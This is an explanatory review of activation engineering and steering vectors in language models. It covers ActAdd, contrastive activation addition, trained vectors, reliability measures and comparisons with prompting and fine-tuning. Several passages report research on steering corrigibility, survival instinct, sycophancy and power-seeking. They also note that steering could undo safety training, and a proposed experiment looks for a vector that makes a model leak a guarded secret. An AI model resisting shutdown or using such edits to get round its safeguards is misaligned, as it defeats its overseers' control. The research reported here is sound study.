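# Activation Engineering and Steering Vectors: Method, Evidence and Limits

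## How adding a vector steers a language model, and why it was proposed for alignment

Activation engineering changes what a language model writes by editing its activations, the numbers it computes while it runs. The most common edit adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations to push the output towards or away from some property, such as a topic, tone or opinion. This leaves the model's weights, the values learned in training, unchanged. Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes the weights, and prompting changes only the input text.

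Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) named the approach in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* and gave a very simple method for it. They hoped the approach would reveal something about how language models work internally and help with alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend for them.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes fragments. GPT-2, the OpenAI model family used in most of the early steering work, usually includes the preceding space in a word's token. For example, " weddings" with a leading space is one token, while "Weddings" is split into "W", "edd" and "ings". Small differences in spacing and capitalization therefore change the tokens used to compute a steering vector.

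A language model first turns each token into a vector, then passes the vectors through a series of layers. GPT-2-XL, the version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights, uses vectors with 1,600 entries and has 48 layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward step processes each position separately. Each layer computes an adjustment and adds it to the vector it receives. The running total at each position is called the residual stream, a term that goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again. One trip through the layers is a forward pass, and the numbers computed along the way are activations.

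This design lets anyone who can run the model pause it between two layers, add a vector to the stream, and have the remaining layers process the result as if an earlier layer had added the vector. There was no guarantee that the model would still produce readable text, since it was never trained on such sums.

### Forerunners

Arithmetic on internal vectors was about ten years old by then. In word embeddings from 2013, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" landed close to "queen". *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric* (2015), by Anders Larsen and colleagues, applied similar arithmetic to images. It averaged the internal vectors of faces with some attribute, subtracted the average for faces without it, and added the difference to other faces. White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, built a "smile vector" this way. Women in the photo collection smiled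 more often than men, so removing a smile also made a face more masculine. White fixed this by balancing the data. Any steering vector can have the same problem, because subtraction keeps every difference between the two sides, including unwanted ones.

Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, kept the weights of a small GPT-2 fixed and searched for vectors by gradient descent, which reduces an error through many small corrections. Each target sentence needed its own search, but the resulting vector made the model write that sentence almost perfectly (above 99 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a reference text). Adding and subtracting averages of these vectors could also flip the sentiment of restaurant reviews.

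*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) is the closest precursor to this method. The project, which Alex Turner supervised, studied a network that guides a simulated mouse towards cheese in a maze. During training the cheese always lay near the top-right corner, and when it lay elsewhere the network sometimes headed for the corner anyway. The team recorded the network's activations at the starting square with cheese in the maze and subtracted those recorded without it. Subtracting the resulting "cheese vector" at every step made the mouse mostly ignore the cheese. Across 100 mazes, the median probability of turning towards it at the deciding fork fell from 0.81 to 0.03. Oddly, adding the vector had no effect. A second vector, for the top-right corner, drew the mouse there when the team added it and had no effect when they subtracted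 it. Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the corner vector produced both effects.

### Activation addition, step by step

Turner's group then carried the subtraction over to language models and called it activation addition, or ActAdd. It needs no gradient descent and only two short texts:

1. Choose two prompts that differ mainly in the desired property, such as "Love" and "Hate". These form a contrast pair. Pad the shorter one with spaces until both have the same number of tokens.
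2. Run the model on each prompt and record the residual stream just before a chosen layer.
3. Subtract the second recording from the first, position by position. The result is the steering vector.
4. Multiply it by a coefficient, which sets the strength. A negative coefficient pushes the other way.
5. Run the model on the user's prompt up to the same layer, add the scaled vector to the first positions of the stream, and let the forward pass finish.

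In symbols, with *h* for the user's activations before the chosen layer, *h*₊ and *h*₋ for those of the two prompts, and *c* for the coefficient:

*h*′ = *h* + *c* (*h*₊ − *h*₋)

As a simplified example, suppose the residual stream held one number at each position instead of 1,600, and there were no second prompt to subtract. Each text given to GPT-2 here starts with a marker, so "I love dogs" takes up four positions and " wedding" takes up two.

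| Value before layer 6 | Marker | "I" | "love" | "dogs" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I love dogs", unedited | −10 | 20 | 35 | 5 |
| "wedding" vector | −10 | 36 | | |
| Sum with coefficient 1 | −20 | 56 | 35 | 5 |
| Sum with coefficient 2 | −30 | 92 | 35 | 5 |

Doubling the coefficient turns the additions of −10 and 36 into −20 and 72. With a real contrast pair, the first column would not change. Tokens cannot attend to later tokens, so the opening marker has the same activations in both prompts, and subtracting one set from the other gives zero.

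The edit does not directly change the positions of "love" and "dogs", but it still affects the continuation because later positions draw on earlier ones through attention in the remaining layers. Editing the last position directly works badly. When the team did this to "I went up to my friend and said", the most likely next words included "party", "ceremony" and "dress". Wedding words appeared more often, 0.87 times per completion compared with 0.70 when the edit was at the front, but the sentences became incoherent.

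### Tests on GPT-2-XL

The best-known demonstration adds a "Love" minus "Hate" vector before layer 6 with a coefficient of 5. Given the opening "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". The steered model continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". The team picked this example from thirty attempts and most of the other published examples from three each, so the samples are better evidence of what the method can do than of its typical results.

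Measurements on whole collections of text are better evidence, and the main one is perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each actual token. A perplexity of 20 means the same average uncertainty as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. If the ratio of the steered model's perplexity to the unsteered model's is below 1, steering made the text easier to predict.

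Turner and colleagues compared adding a "weddings" vector (the activations for the word minus those for a blank, with coefficient 1) to putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence.

| Perplexity ratio | Wedding sentences | Other sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | 0.875 | 0.994 |
| Word in front | 0.890 | 1.132 |

The vector and the extra word made wedding sentences more predictable by a similar amount. The extra word also made unrelated sentences 13 percent harder to predict, while the vector barely affected them, so the vector does not seem to act as a hidden extra token. The test provides little evidence about how steering compares with good prompting, because anyone who wanted text about weddings would write more than the single word. Later comparisons used more serious prompts.

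Other checks supported the same conclusion. Across 300,000 web documents, the vector improved the model's predictions more when wedding words were more frequent. On nearly 30,000 fill-in-the-blank sentences about everyday facts, it barely changed how often the right answer appeared among the model's top guesses. This tested simple recall, and the authors had not examined reasoning.

Steering was strongest and damage was least at different layers, so a single figure for either one hides the tradeoff. Wedding words appeared in more than 90 percent of completions when the vector was added at layer 6, the best layer for this purpose, compared with about 2 percent without steering. But additions before layer 9 made the model noticeably worse at predicting sentences about the shipping industry. The favorable ratios in the table come from layer 16.

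Steering also made the output of other models less fluent. With Meta's OPT, adding the "Love" minus "Hate" vector raised the share of negative film reviews that the model continued positively from 0.445 to 0.564, but disfluency, measured as the output's perplexity under a separate model, rose from 9.4 to 21. With LLaMA-3, the share rose more, from 0.417 to 0.669, and disfluency rose from 6.1 to 15.2.

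### Is it only noise, or only an extra word?

These edits are large. The "Anger" minus "Calm" vector works when added before layer 20 with a coefficient of 10, which makes it nearly ten times as long as the activations it is added to. The layers rescale the residual stream before using it, so roughly nine tenths of their input then comes from the vector. A sceptic might suspect that any disturbance this large would change the text strikingly.

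As a check, Turner and colleagues added random vectors scaled to the length of the anger vector at coefficient 1. The completions looked much like ordinary ones. At ten times that length, the output shifted noticeably but stayed about as coherent as before. Over dozens of prompts, the anger vector changed the next-token probabilities less than a random vector did. Producing anger therefore depends on the vector's direction, not only its length.

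A second control also tested whether steering merely acts like an extra word in the prompt. If it did, adding the token embedding of "Anger" minus that of "Calm" at layer 20 should make completions angrier, since a token embedding is the vector the model assigns to a word before the first layer. Adding this difference had little or no visible effect. Activations from just before layer 2 made some completions angrier, but less reliably than activations from layer 20, even after the team scaled them up to match. Most of the vector's effect therefore comes from what the first twenty layers compute from the word. This evidence is weaker than the perplexity result because it rests on reading sample completions for one emotion, but the two agree.

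### What did not work

Turner's team spent about an hour looking for a vector that would make GPT-2-XL write in French and did not find one. The vector for "Je m'appelle" minus "My name is" produced English sentences that used "appelle" as a word for a mare. The team did not rule out having missed an easy solution.

Conditional instructions also failed. The team built a vector from a sentence promising to follow the word "goose" with a special shriek, and added it to a passage about geese in New York. The model produced garbled text that included bits of shrieking. A steering vector seemed able to make the model bring up a subject, but not follow a rule about when to do so.

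The effect of the vector's strength was erratic. Adding a wedding vector before layer 20 with a coefficient of 100 wrecked the model's grammar, while adding "Anger" minus "Calm" at the same layer with a coefficient of 2,000 still gave readable text. Each layer rescales its input, so once the vector dominates the residual stream, a larger coefficient adds little. This explains why a coefficient of 2,000 need not make the text unreadable, but the team could not explain why 100 wrecked the grammar with the wedding vector.

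The results were just as sensitive to the choice of words. Adding "Love" without subtracting "Hate" left the text as hostile as before. "Anger" minus "Calm" worked, but a lower-case version barely worked, though its vector was of similar length. When Turner and colleagues tried their examples on the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama, the anger vector failed, as did one meant to stop the model from talking about people getting hurt and one meant to make it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. A vector made from a single contrast pair also captures quirks of the wording, which is why later methods average over many pairs.

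### The hope for interpretability

A language model keeps writing sensible sentences, shifted in the intended direction, when someone adds a vector to its activations partway through its computation. Most computer programs would crash or print nonsense if someone altered their working memory this way. Turner and colleagues took the result as support for the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. If "love as opposed to hate" is about the same direction across many prompts, adding it should have roughly the effect they observed.

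The usual evidence for such directions came from probes, simple classifiers that researchers train to read a property off the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it, and the probe may have learned something merely correlated with the property. In steering, researchers change the activations and observe the output, which gives evidence about cause. The researchers who tested the wedding vector limited their conclusion to the contexts they had examined. For one prompt, they found that adding only the first 70 percent of the vector's 1,600 entries produced *more* wedding words than adding all of them, which is hard to fit into a simple account of these directions. Later work tested linearity more rigorously.

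Steering can also help researchers decide where to look inside a network. In the maze network, the cheese vector led Mini and colleagues to a layer with 128 channels, each a grid of activations covering the whole maze. They found that eleven of these channels tracked the cheese. Setting a single activation in one of them to a high value often sent the mouse to the matching spot in the maze. This did not work for every spot, and moving the cheese itself worked better, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the team had not found.

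### The hope for alignment

The maze work also led Turner to conjecture, early in 2023, that adding vectors in this simple way could deeply change properties of a model that matter for alignment, without retraining. The clearest example would be a "niceness vector".

The proposal drew on shard theory, the view that a trained network has several goals, none of them overriding, and that the situation determines which is active. On this view, the weights store all the goals, and the activations carry the information about which one is active. Editing the activations might therefore change the active goal.

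Turner named three conditions that would together be enough for steering to switch on, say, a motive to be helpful:

1. The network's weights already contain circuitry for helpfulness.
2. Some direction in activation space engages that circuitry more strongly, without much interference with the network's other abilities.
3. Some pair of inputs has activations that differ mainly along that direction.

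The first condition limits steering to what the model has already learned in training, so Turner did not expect it to replace training from human feedback even if everything else went well. Turner thought the second condition was probably true if shard theory is right, and the third likely given the second. In practice, it is hard to know which pair meets the third condition. White's smile vector shows that a pair of averages can look right but produce a vector that also changes something else.

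Meeting these conditions doesn't require a full account of how the circuitry works, which was the method's attraction. Reverse-engineering a large network is slow, and Turner argued that people should be able to choose among a network's goals at run time without finishing that work first. As evidence, he cited the maze experiment, in which the team had redirected the mouse while understanding little of the mechanism.

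The maze results support this less firmly than they first appear to. Subtracting the cheese vector often made the network act as if there were no cheese at that spot, and the vector carried over to other mazes mainly when their cheese was in or near the same place. The subtraction therefore seems to have changed whether the network detected the cheese, while leaving the goal of reaching it intact. That would also explain why adding the vector did nothing, since the network had already detected the cheese. The top-right vector is a better candidate for an edit to a goal, although it also worked in only one direction.

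Turner and colleagues also argued that steering is practical because it needs only forward passes, takes up no room in the prompt, and can be finely adjusted in strength, whereas a word is either in the prompt or absent. They hoped it might also control properties that neither prompts nor fine-tuning can, a claim left for later comparisons to test. But they warned that the same ability could be dangerous, because activation engineering may bring back unwanted behaviour if safety training has only made it unlikely rather than removing it from the weights.

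The team said they did not know how useful the method would be. Developers might one day adjust a model's values by adding a vector with a coefficient of 3, or the method might be good for little more than amusing changes of style. A colleague, Tristan Hume, suggested an experiment that would help distinguish these possibilities. Researchers would instruct a capable model to guard a secret unless it receives a password, confirm that it does so, and then look for an "I can't keep secrets" vector that makes it reveal the secret in many situations. Turner estimated a 65 percent chance that a competent team could do this within eight months.

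## Building a steering vector from many examples and predicting whether it will work

Averaging over hundreds of contrast pairs removes many of the quirks that a single pair leaves in a steering vector, because accidental differences vary between pairs and tend to cancel, while the shared difference remains. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) used this idea to build contrastive activation addition (CAA), a method that much of the later research adopted. Some papers cite the paper under Nina Panickssery's earlier surname, Rimsky.

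### Pairs that differ by one letter

CAA starts from multiple-choice questions, each with one answer that shows the behaviour and one that shows its opposite. One question about corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction and modification, asks whether the model consents to using more slang, as its developers would like, with A for yes and B for no. The researcher appends "A" to one copy of the question and "B" to another, runs the model on both, and records the residual stream at the letter.

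Both copies of a question are identical up to the answer letter, so subtracting their activations cancels out topic, length and phrasing. The difference that remains comes from the letter and the answer it stands for. The answer that shows the behaviour should therefore be A in some questions and B in others, or the vector will mostly encode the difference between the two letters.

For *n* questions, with *a*⁺ᵢ and *a*⁻ᵢ for the activations at the two letters in question *i*, the vector at a given layer is

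*v* = (1/*n*) Σ (*a*⁺ᵢ − *a*⁻ᵢ)

This difference in means is the average activation on answers that show the behaviour minus the average on answers that show the opposite. The team used between 290 pairs of answers for corrigibility and 1,000 for hallucination and sycophancy.

The method assumes that forcing the model to answer with a particular letter puts it in roughly the same state as showing the behaviour would. To check this, the team let Llama 2 keep writing after a forced answer, and it typically justified that answer. Other researchers later found exceptions.

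### Choosing the layer, coefficient and positions

A steering vector is useful only at a layer where the model already represents the behaviour. To find such layers, Panickssery and colleagues plotted the activations along the two directions in which they varied most. In early layers, the points clustered only by answer letter. About a third of the way through the network, they also began to cluster by behaviour, sometimes abruptly. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the split between refusing and complying was visible at layer 10 but not at layer 9.

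To choose the layer, the team then added each vector at every layer in turn, with coefficients of 1 and −1, and looked for the largest effect. The best layer was about 13 in the 7-billion-parameter model and usually 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter one. A vector from layer 13 also worked at other layers, sometimes better at earlier ones, but its effect dropped steeply around layer 17. The model may already have used the relevant information by then.

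This sweep used the same held-out questions later used to measure the effect, which slightly favours the chosen layer. The bias is probably small, because a later group that used separate questions to choose the layer also picked layer 13 for the smaller model.

Before choosing coefficients, the team rescaled the vectors so that a coefficient of 1 changed the activations by the same amount for every behaviour. They did not equalize the vectors' lengths across layers, because activations grow as they pass through the network. Human readers and OpenAI's GPT-4 both judged free-form answers to be worse at larger coefficients, so the team used only a narrow range of coefficients.

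CAA adds the vector with equal strength at every position after the user's prompt, whereas ActAdd edits the first positions. CAA therefore doesn't change how the model processes the prompt. However, editing so many positions limits how strong the vector can be before the text gets worse. The CAA paper suggested that editing a smaller, better-chosen set of positions might give a better tradeoff.

### Seven behaviours in Llama 2 Chat

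The original tests are now mainly of historical interest. They used two sizes of Llama 2 Chat, Meta's 2023 chat model, and seven behaviours: coordinating with other AIs, corrigibility, hallucination, preferring immediate rewards, survival instinct, sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy) and refusal. For each behaviour, the team measured the average probability that the model gave to the matching answer on 50 held-out questions. They also combined steering with system prompts, standing instructions that come before the conversation. The results for two behaviours in the 13-billion model show how much the outcome varied:

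| Behaviour and system prompt | Coefficient −1 | 0 | +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility, no prompt | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Corrigibility, encouraging prompt | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Corrigibility, discouraging prompt | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Sycophancy, no prompt | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Sycophancy, encouraging prompt | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Sycophancy, discouraging prompt | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

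The corrigibility vector worked as hoped, but adding the sycophancy vector made sycophantic answers slightly less likely, whatever the system prompt. The same happened in the smaller model, where their likelihood fell from 0.69 to 0.62. These results are hard to reconcile with the team's summary that CAA consistently steered all seven behaviours on multiple-choice questions.

In free-form answers, however, the sycophancy vector changed the model's behaviour in the intended direction. GPT-4 scored the 7-billion-parameter model's answers for sycophancy on a scale from 0 to 10. Adding the vector raised the average score from 0.58 to 1.26, and subtracting it lowered the average to 0.26. A score of 1.26 is still low, so the model was not very sycophantic even with the vector added.

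The label "survival instinct" is reversed in these results. GPT-4 was instructed to give 10 points for complete comfort with being switched off, and in the published example the model accepted being unplugged when the team *added* the vector.

Each system prompt was about a sentence long. One, for example, was an instruction to always be willing to be corrected. The vector alone scored slightly higher than the prompt alone for corrigibility (0.83 against 0.79) and lower for preferring immediate rewards (0.66 against 0.81). Using both gave the highest score for five of the seven behaviours. For refusal, the prompt alone reached 0.95, and adding the vector lowered this to 0.92. The team acknowledged that better prompts might have had a larger effect.

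For the comparison with fine-tuning, they trained the 7-billion model on the same multiple-choice questions and again had GPT-4 rate free-form answers:

| Behaviour | Neither | Steering | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 2.82 | 4.70 | 6.49 | 7.28 |
| Immediate rewards | 1.65 | 4.38 | 3.50 | 6.16 |
| Sycophancy | 0.58 | 1.26 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Refusal | 4.62 | 4.62 | 5.34 | 4.42 |

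Steering added to the effect of fine-tuning in both directions for three of the seven behaviours. It also took under five minutes on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning took ten minutes on two. But the team did not tune the settings for fine-tuning, and the sycophancy training clearly failed, reaching only 44 percent accuracy on held-out questions. The results are therefore better evidence that the two methods can be combined than that either is superior.

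The team checked for side effects with MMLU, a test of general knowledge in 57 subjects, reduced to two answer choices per question. The 13-billion-parameter model gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it. Random guessing would score 0.5, so the worst case lost almost half of the model's margin over chance, though the team judged the effect insignificant.

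### Training a vector instead

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, questioned whether the activation at a forced answer letter represents the behaviour. One wealth-seeking question asks about buried gold that the user could secretly keep. Llama 2 was forced to answer in favour of keeping it, but went on to advise against it, even with the CAA vector added. Such mismatches were common when the forced answer was unethical. In these cases, CAA averages activations from a model that is about to contradict the answer it was given.

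Their alternative, bi-directional preference optimization (BiPO), works from what the model is likely to write. The training data are questions *q*, each with one complete response that shows the behaviour (*r*₊) and one that shows the opposite (*r*₋). The vector *v* starts at zero. Gradient descent then adjusts it, leaving the model's weights alone, to reduce

−log σ( *dβ* [ log( *p*(*r*₊ | *q*, *dv*) / *p*(*r*₊ | *q*) ) − log( *p*(*r*₋ | *q*, *dv*) / *p*(*r*₋ | *q*) ) ] )

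Here *p*(*r* | *q*, *dv*) is the probability of a response when *dv* is added to the activations, and *p*(*r* | *q*) is its probability without steering. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant *β* controls how far the steered model can move from the original. At each step, *d* is randomly either 1 or −1. When *d* is 1, the loss falls if adding the vector makes the model favour *r*₊ over *r*₋ more than it did without steering. When *d* is −1, the loss falls if subtracting the vector makes the model favour *r*₋ over *r*₊ more than it did without steering. The procedure thus trains the vector to work both when added and when subtracted, unlike the vectors in the maze experiments.

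On Llama 2 Chat, trained vectors moved GPT-4's ratings of four personas over a wider range than CAA did. The average power-seeking rating, on a scale from 1 to 4, was 1.67 without steering, 2.38 with the vector added and 1.20 with it subtracted. MMLU accuracy stayed between 0.454 and 0.460, compared with 0.459 without steering. However, training them requires an optimization run for each behaviour and a set of full written responses, while CAA requires only forward passes and answer letters.

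### Averages that hide failures

All the scores so far are averages, and an average can rise while many individual answers move the wrong way. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to measure the effect of steering on each input. They applied CAA to 40 datasets, using the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba.

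Their measure uses logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens before turning them into probabilities. For each question, they subtracted the logit of the opposite answer from that of the matching answer. They repeated this at seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope is the "steerability", which is positive if the vector works as intended, zero if it has no effect, and negative if it has the opposite effect.

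Slopes varied widely within every dataset. In several datasets the vector backfired on almost half of the inputs. Some behaviours hardly responded at all.

Part of the variation came from the answer format. Tan's group had balanced the data so that the matching answer was A as often as B, and "Yes" as often as "No" where those were the options. The vectors still worked better when the matching answer had a particular label, which differed between datasets. In some datasets, this effect accounted for much of the variation. Balancing the examples keeps the labels from influencing the averaged vector, but evidently doesn't make the vector work equally well under every label.

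Datasets that steered well in one model tended to steer well in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). How well steering works therefore seems to depend more on the behaviour and examples than on which of these two models is used.

Tan and colleagues also tested vectors under system and user prompts that differed from those used to build them. Vectors that worked well in the original setting mostly kept working, though less well on average. They carried over better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a problem for using steering to produce behaviour that a model does not normally show.

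*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested whether better examples could fix the problem. It compared seven ways of writing them for 36 of these behaviours in Llama 2, using combinations of forced answers, explicit instructions to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. No format clearly beat the others. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of test inputs, and this share ranged from 3 to 50 percent across datasets.

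Vectors for the same behaviour often pointed in very different directions depending on the format, yet had similar average effects. A vector that works therefore shouldn't be treated as the model's only direction for that behaviour.

### Do the examples agree with each other?

The datasets did differ in how well their individual activation differences agreed. Braun and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is the dot product of the vectors divided by the product of their lengths, and it ranges from 1 for the same direction, through 0 for a right angle, to −1 for opposite directions. Directional agreement is the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the steering vector.

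An invented example with two-number activations shows why this matters. Suppose two behaviours have three contrast pairs each:

| | Differences | Steering vector | Cosines with the vector | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour 1 | (2, 1), (3, −1), (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 0.89, 0.95, 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Behaviour 2 | (2, 3), (3, −4), (1, 1) | (2, 0) | 0.55, 0.60, 0.71 | 0.62 |

The first cosine, for instance, is (2 × 2 + 1 × 0) / (√5 × 2) ≈ 0.89. Both behaviours produce the same steering vector, so nobody could tell them apart by inspecting it, but it fits behaviour 1 much better. In the second pair of behaviour 1, moving from the opposite answer to the matching one takes a shift of (3, −1), so adding (2, 0) leaves an error of (1, −1), about 1.4 long. The second pair of behaviour 2 needs a shift of (3, −4), so adding (2, 0) leaves an error of (1, −4), about 4.1 long.

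Differences that disagree also partly cancel when averaged. The differences for behaviour 1 have an average length of 2.1, and their average vector has length 2, so little cancels. Those for behaviour 2 have an average length of 3.3, and much of that cancels. Braun (2025) found this pattern in Llama 2 in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis that extends the same experiments. Individual differences were typically about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable datasets, and more than four times as long for the least steerable.

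The other predictor is how cleanly the two classes of activation separate. Draw a line through the average activation for matching answers and the average for opposite ones, and project every activation onto it. The separation index is

*d*′ = |*μ*₊ − *μ*₋| / √( ½ (*σ*₊² + *σ*₋²) )

where *μ*₊ and *μ*₋ are the two averages along the line and *σ*₊ and *σ*₋ the standard deviations. If the averages lie at 1 and −1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, *d*′ is 4 and the classes barely overlap. With standard deviations of 2, *d*′ is 1 and they overlap heavily. A constant push along the line then leaves many inputs on the wrong side or moves them needlessly far.

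Both measures correlated with larger effects and with fewer inputs moving the wrong way. They are computed from the activations used to build the vector, so a builder can check them before generating any steered text. Adding more pairs will not make steering work well for a behaviour that scores badly. Braun found that for most datasets, a vector built from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one built from 500. More data beyond that point mainly gives a more precise estimate of the same average.

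Directional agreement is useful for comparing behaviours within one prompt format, but it is a poor guide to choosing the format. Adding instructions or worked examples to the training prompts raised agreement considerably without making the resulting vectors steer any better. This is probably because every pair then contains the same added text, which pushes all the differences in the same direction whether or not that improves steering.

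Braun concluded that the unreliable behaviours probably lack a representation that any single direction approximates well. The thesis also reports that classifiers using a different direction could fully separate the two classes, even for hard-to-steer behaviours. This is weak evidence, because the classifiers were tested on the same 1,000 activations they were trained on. Each activation has 4,096 entries, and with that many entries a classifier can separate almost any 1,000 points.

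### Newer models and free-form text

Braun's evidence came from one 2023 model. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) repeated the test on six newer models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, using 38 datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety. They measured directional agreement and a signal-to-noise ratio, defined as the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the two classes. Unlike *d*′, this ratio includes variance in every direction, even those that steering does not change.

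Across the models, the ratio's correlation with steerability ranged from 0.69 to 0.82, and directional agreement's ranged from 0.63 to 0.82. Bhattarai and Alhanai call the ratio the best predictor, but directional agreement had a slightly higher rank correlation in all six models, so there is little reason to prefer one over the other. Both relationships held after controlling for the dataset and the layer.

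To find out why the measures work, Bhattarai and Alhanai generated artificial activations containing a known "true" direction mixed with many irrelevant ones. They computed a CAA vector from these activations and compared it with the true direction. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the two matched, and almost no correlation with how much the underlying directions overlapped. High scores therefore seem to mean that averaging has found the right direction. However, the simulation assumes that such a direction exists, which is in doubt for the behaviours that steer badly.

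*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) offers a different check, which takes one forward pass. It uses the "logit lens", which applies the model's final conversion into token scores to an intermediate layer. Steering should work where the vector, converted this way, gives a high score to the token it is meant to promote. This measure's correlation with steering success was 0.63 to 0.92 across layers and 0.86 to 0.91 across concepts. It suits concepts tied to particular words better than a disposition such as corrigibility, which has no single corresponding token.

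Most of this evidence concerns shifts between two short answers. In free-form text, strong steering can also produce the desired property but ruin the answer. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 1.4 million steered responses from three small models with up to 3 billion parameters, across 150 concepts, 50 prompts and a range of coefficients. They counted a response as a success only if it showed the concept and still answered the prompt coherently.

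As the coefficient rose, success first increased and then declined, while incoherent answers became steadily more common. The best range of coefficients differed greatly between concepts, and for some it was very narrow. Overall success rates were only 11 to 23 percent, depending on the model and the type of vector. These figures include coefficients that were too low or too high, so a tuned vector should do better. Formatting, such as emojis or capital letters, was harder to steer than personas and topics, although it is easy to check and to request in a prompt.

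Finding a good coefficient normally requires generating and grading many full responses. Fan and colleagues instead compared the model's activations with and without steering over the first six tokens, and trained a classifier to predict whether the full response would be too weakly steered, successful or incoherent. On concepts absent from its training data, the classifier's F1 score was about 0.7. F1 is a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. Choosing the coefficient from these predictions gave nearly the best achievable results with a small fraction of the computation.

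## Judging steering against prompting and fine-tuning

Anyone who wants a model to be more truthful or more formal can already write a prompt or fine-tune the weights. Steering is worth the extra work only where it does better than those methods or does something they can't. The CAA paper's early comparison did not settle whether it does, because it used one-sentence prompts and fine-tuning settings that had not been optimized.

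In a fair test, researchers put as much effort into the prompt and the fine-tuning as into the steering vector. They score full written answers as well as multiple-choice ones, read the test questions, and measure behaviours they did not intend to change. A team at Google DeepMind learned much of this from its own mistakes.

### An advantage that vanished with the next Gemini

Turner and Kurzeja wanted to make Google's Gemini 1.5 models more truthful. CAA had worked on Gemini 1.0, but early tests suggested that it did not work on 1.5, so they trained vectors with BiPO instead, using 256 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions.

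They gave the same 256 questions to two rival methods. One put them all in the prompt, with their answers, as worked examples. The other was low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes each weight matrix *W* and learns a small correction to it:

*W*′ = *W* + *AB*

Here *A* has only *r* columns and *B* has *r* rows. If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096 and *r* is 1, LoRA learns 8,192 numbers for that matrix instead of about 16.8 million. A steering vector is even smaller, with one number for each entry of the residual stream at a single layer.

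| TruthfulQA accuracy | First Gemini 1.5 Flash | Next version |
|---|---|---|
| No examples, no steering | 74.6% | 75% |
| 256 examples in the prompt | 78.8% | 95% |
| Trained steering vector | up 16 points | 92.6% |
| LoRA | up 17.8 points | at least 95% |

The vector improved the newer model's score about as much as the older one's, but examples in the prompt helped the newer model far more than the older one. On a validation set of 256 questions, the gap between 92.6 and 95 percent is about six questions, so the result is better evidence that steering no longer beat prompting than that it did worse.

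Other encouraging results reversed. On the first version, a judge model rated the steered model's free-form answers better 56.6 percent of the time. On the next version, steering made such answers slightly worse, and the team confirmed this by rating pairs of answers blind. A team inside Google that had strongly preferred steered outputs to prompted ones now strongly preferred the prompted ones.

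The team later found that reversed labels had made the vector seem to generalise to HaluEval, a test of whether a model can recognise a made-up answer. Reported accuracy on one part of the test had risen from 25 to 56 percent. If each question had two possible answers, accuracy actually fell from 75 to 44 percent.

The team then read the questions by hand and concluded that both datasets were poor in their multiple-choice form. The vector may only have helped the model spot patterns in the wording of TruthfulQA's answers. That doubt also applies to the LoRA and prompting scores, which came from the same questions.

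### AxBench: 500 concepts and a stricter score

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve ways of making a model work a given concept into its answers. The team used two sizes of Google's open Gemma 2 model, two layers in each, and 500 concepts per layer. Each concept had 144 training examples, half of which contained it. For the prompting baseline, another language model wrote a prompt for each concept. For steering, the team tried 14 strengths on five instructions and tested the best strength on five others.

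A judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for containing the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c*)

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall, but a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. A method therefore can't score well by repeating the concept in gibberish, or by writing a good answer that ignores the concept.

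| Method | Average score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 |
| LoRA | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a trained steering vector | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 |

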